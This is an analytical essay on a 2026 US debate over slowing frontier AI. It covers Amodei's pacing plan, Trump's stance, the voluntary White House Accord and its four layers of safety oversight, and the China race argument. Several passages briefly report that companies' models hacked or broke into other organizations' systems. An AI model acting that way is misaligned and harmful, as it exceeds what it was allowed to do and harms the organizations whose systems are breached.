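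The other leaders responded the same day. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared, which surprised many commentators on AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the direction that evening. Altman agreed even though he had told the Senate in 2025 that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous" in the race. Competition with China was continuing, so fear of it had not fixed his position permanently.

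Amodei proposed three steps:

- Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of ongoing access its employees have, much as banks sometimes have government supervisors working inside them. Anthropic committed to this immediately and asked governments to require it of the others.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
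- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, with ways of checking compliance.

He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and evaluators to confirm that they had, but he did not propose a halt. He argued that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

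Amodei's plan also accepted much of the race framing. He wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. Suppose the lead is six months, the figure Senator Lummis gave in 2025, and Chinese companies keep working at full speed. If American companies work at half speed, China catches up after a year, in which the Americans make six months' worth of progress, so the slowdown has gained six months. Amodei thought that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger, so a six-month lead would not be enough. He therefore also wanted an agreement with China, as well as tighter chip export controls and better protection against theft to preserve the lead.

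Two critics attacked the plan from opposite sides. David Sacks, formerly Trump's White House adviser on AI, argued that slowing down would let adversaries catch up. He dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their call was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favor the companies already in the lead. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agreed that the United States could not stop alone, but said that Amodei had mostly asserted, rather than shown, that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. He asked which capabilities the lead concerned, how large it had to be, and why the United States would control an AI powerful enough to make everything else irrelevant.

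### From "hoax" to deadlines

Trump objected to slowing down both because of competition with China and because he dismissed warnings about AI's dangers. On September 13, at his golf resort in Ireland, he said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to stay ahead, because "whoever wins with AI wins". He also said that "negative forces" were raising "things that won't happen". The next day he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press report *Trump calls AI risks a "hoax"*. This second objection would apply even if China had no AI industry, so competition with China was not his only reason, and perhaps not the main one. He did allow that "we can put guardrails".

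Congressional leaders were divided. House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, warned that rushed regulation could hand China an advantage, but he wanted to meet with the industry to agree on safeguards. The Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, called for immediate action, and Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wanted a full pause on AI that improves itself. Berkowitz reported that some members begged Johnson to keep the House in session. Gonzalez (2026) reported in *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* that experts feared time to regulate AI was running out as the midterm elections approached.

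Trump was due to meet China's president, Xi Jinping, the following week. Neither leader seemed interested in a slowdown (Forlini, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown*, 2026). The White House took steps toward a hotline with China for reporting incidents, which Amodei later applauded. But Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

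On September 29 Trump hosted the AI industry's leaders and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with them. An executive order he signed that day told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" as the term for AI in general, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that he also promised not to "stifle" a technology he expected to outdo the Industrial Revolution.

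On October 4, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*). The two remarks are compatible if he meant guardrails that companies adopt themselves.

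The task force then set deadlines for the companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the commitments that the White House published on December 3. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should "aim" to have held a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

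### What the accord requires

The six signatories are Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI company. Microsoft and Amazon are not among them. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. It watches for risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons, and it should ensure that its models do not hack other systems.
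2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The accord is entirely voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) pointed out that it states no consequences for a company that ignores it. A company that broke its promise would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger. It would still have to obey existing laws, including California's reporting rules. The December dates don't change this, and Stan notes that the auditors have no date by which to finish their work. A company could hire an auditor on December 31 and meet that deadline before the auditor had examined anything.

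Supporters of binding rules wanted much more than the accord. In November, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. The table compares his proposals with the accord.

| Subject | What Amodei asked for | What the companies and the White House agreed |
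|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Evaluators with ongoing access like that of employees, required by law | An outside auditor or evaluator, chosen by the company |
| Speed | Limits on unchecked progress and on AI improving itself | No limit |
| Coordination between companies | Common standards and a shared pace, with government help | Regular meetings on standards and best practices |
| China | A verifiable agreement, with chip controls kept in place | Nothing in the accord; a hotline, arranged separately |
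| Legal force | Legislation | A remark that codifying the measures may eventually make sense |

Others went further than Amodei. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a Center for AI Safety newsletter, described the launch of Team Human, a campaign for an international agreement to slow AI down. The accord meets none of these demands. It comes closest on outside checks, and Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November anyway.

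The missing help with coordination matters because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products. Amodei had asked Washington for a waiver for this reason. Sacks ignored the problem when he made his dare. Each company may slow down alone and lose customers, but the companies can't safely agree to slow down together without the government's permission. Trump called the accord "tremendous self-policing", yet it leaves out the form of self-policing that the company leaders had most wanted the government to enable.

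### Whether the China argument prevented rules

Framing AI development as a race with China could have prevented binding rules, turned them into voluntary commitments, or shifted their focus from safety to national security.

The evidence that the China argument prevented rules is suggestive but incomplete. Trump and Johnson both cited China, and no federal safety law followed. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) writes that Trump sees AI as a contest with China and favors minimal regulation to keep the American lead. But Trump had revoked Biden's AI safety order on his first day back in office, and he thought the main danger was a hoax. The China argument would have crowded out regulation in his case only if he had given up a rule he otherwise wanted. Congress had also been deadlocked over preemption for more than a year. Johnson is a more likely case of crowding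 out, since he wanted some safeguards and worried about China, but he asked for a meeting with companies and did not drop a particular bill.

The second effect is more plausible. In 2025 the administration treated a hands-off policy as the way to win. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes its turn toward caution. The accord increased oversight from that starting point despite the fear of China, but it is much weaker than the bills that some members of Congress wanted. Trump's November condition, that guardrails must not leave the country far behind, suggests that he used China to limit how strict the rules could be, and that the hacking incidents and the coming election led him to accept some rules. Nobody can observe what he would have accepted without a Chinese rival.

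Security is prominent. The director of national intelligence leads the task force, and the accord mentions cyberattacks and weapons. But the accord also covers whether models behave as intended, the central concern of AI safety. Its language on hacking followed incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed about their own models, not Chinese ones. Those incidents explain the emphasis on security at least as well as the race with China does.

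### Lost jobs and the midterm campaigns

None of the main participants in the September dispute linked lost jobs to China in the remarks that reporters quoted. Amodei listed "serious economic disruption" among AI's risks but attributed it to the technology, and Trump spoke of China gaining an advantage. In his 2024 statement on port automation, by contrast, Trump had blamed foreign companies for wanting machines that would hurt American workers. In September 2026, eleven days before the accord, he signed the order connecting technology layoffs with H-1B visa holders. The administration blamed foreign workers for layoffs in the same month that it cited a foreign rival as a reason not to slow AI, but it made the two arguments in separate documents.

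The accord contains no protections for workers, although people in the AP-NORC poll ranked protecting workers about as high as keeping AI under human control. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his greatest worry about AI was job losses, including his own. He pictured self-driving trucks running day and night on the interstate and did not mention China. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, did mention China, but she rejected the idea that Americans must do something because the Chinese are doing it. Two interviews are weak evidence about the country, but neither person made the connection that the three-step argument predicts.

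AI entered the midterm campaigns mainly through opposition to new data centers, which became an issue for candidates in both parties. Newsweek reported that the backlash was putting candidates in an unfamiliar position, according to the summary in *Media Monitor* (2026). Local residents usually object because of electricity, water and land rather than lost jobs or foreign rivals. Candidates who defend data centers can still point to China, as in the message Navigator Research tested, or to construction jobs.

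The same summary cites a Newsweek report that competition with China was producing unusually broad agreement in Congress on AI legislation. That seems to contradict Garekar's description of a divided Congress. Both could be right if members agree on measures aimed at China, such as limits on chip sales, but disagree about duties for American companies.

The election also gave each side a reason to doubt the other's motives. Sacks suggested that the slowdown call might be an "election-season psyop". Berkowitz thought the companies might be trying to avoid a crackdown whose terms others would set. Trump had a reason to be seen taking action, since 67 percent of adults disapproved of his handling of AI. These motives could have led to the accord even if nobody had changed their mind about the risks.

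### The case for voluntary terms, and the case against

Speed is the best argument for a voluntary agreement. Congress had failed for years to pass an AI safety law, while the accord took less than three weeks. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also describes political institutions as slow compared with AI. Companies can update their own controls as models change, whereas a test written into law may soon be outdated. Vance said the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

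Competition is another argument for voluntary commitments over a federal law. A federal law would bind American companies and leave Chinese developers free to continue, at least until the two governments reached an agreement. A voluntary promise lets a company change course if a rival suddenly pulls ahead. Voluntary practices can also spread. Amodei says that when job applicants choose Anthropic because of a safety practice and tell the companies they turned down, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is his account of his own company, but it describes a real way competition can reward caution.

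The case against starts from the same competition. A company that delays a model for testing bears the cost alone, while everyone benefits from avoiding an accident, so each company has a reason to leave the caution to others. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry police itself in these conditions and points out that Amodei's own company was winning the commercial race he wanted to slow. According to Basu, The New York Times reported on the day of the accord that leaders at OpenAI had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models broke into other organizations' systems. If that is accurate, an internal team was not enough at one of the six signatories, and the outside auditor would need some power to make executives listen.

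Binding rules can also be ineffective. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is tiny for a company like OpenAI, which was reportedly seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. An effective law would need penalties large enough to matter to such companies, or a power to hold back a release, which the Senate draft in September proposed.

The China argument is a serious objection to a speed limit without an agreement with Beijing, but a poor objection to making the accord's audits compulsory. If an outside audit takes two weeks, it takes that long whether a company agreed to it in the East Room or Congress required it, so making it compulsory does not in itself reduce the American lead. The argument favors the voluntary version only if the law would demand more, involve more paperwork, or stop companies from skipping the audit when they were in a hurry, and the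 last of these is a reason to want the law. A speed limit is meant to delay development, and every month of delay reduces the lead.
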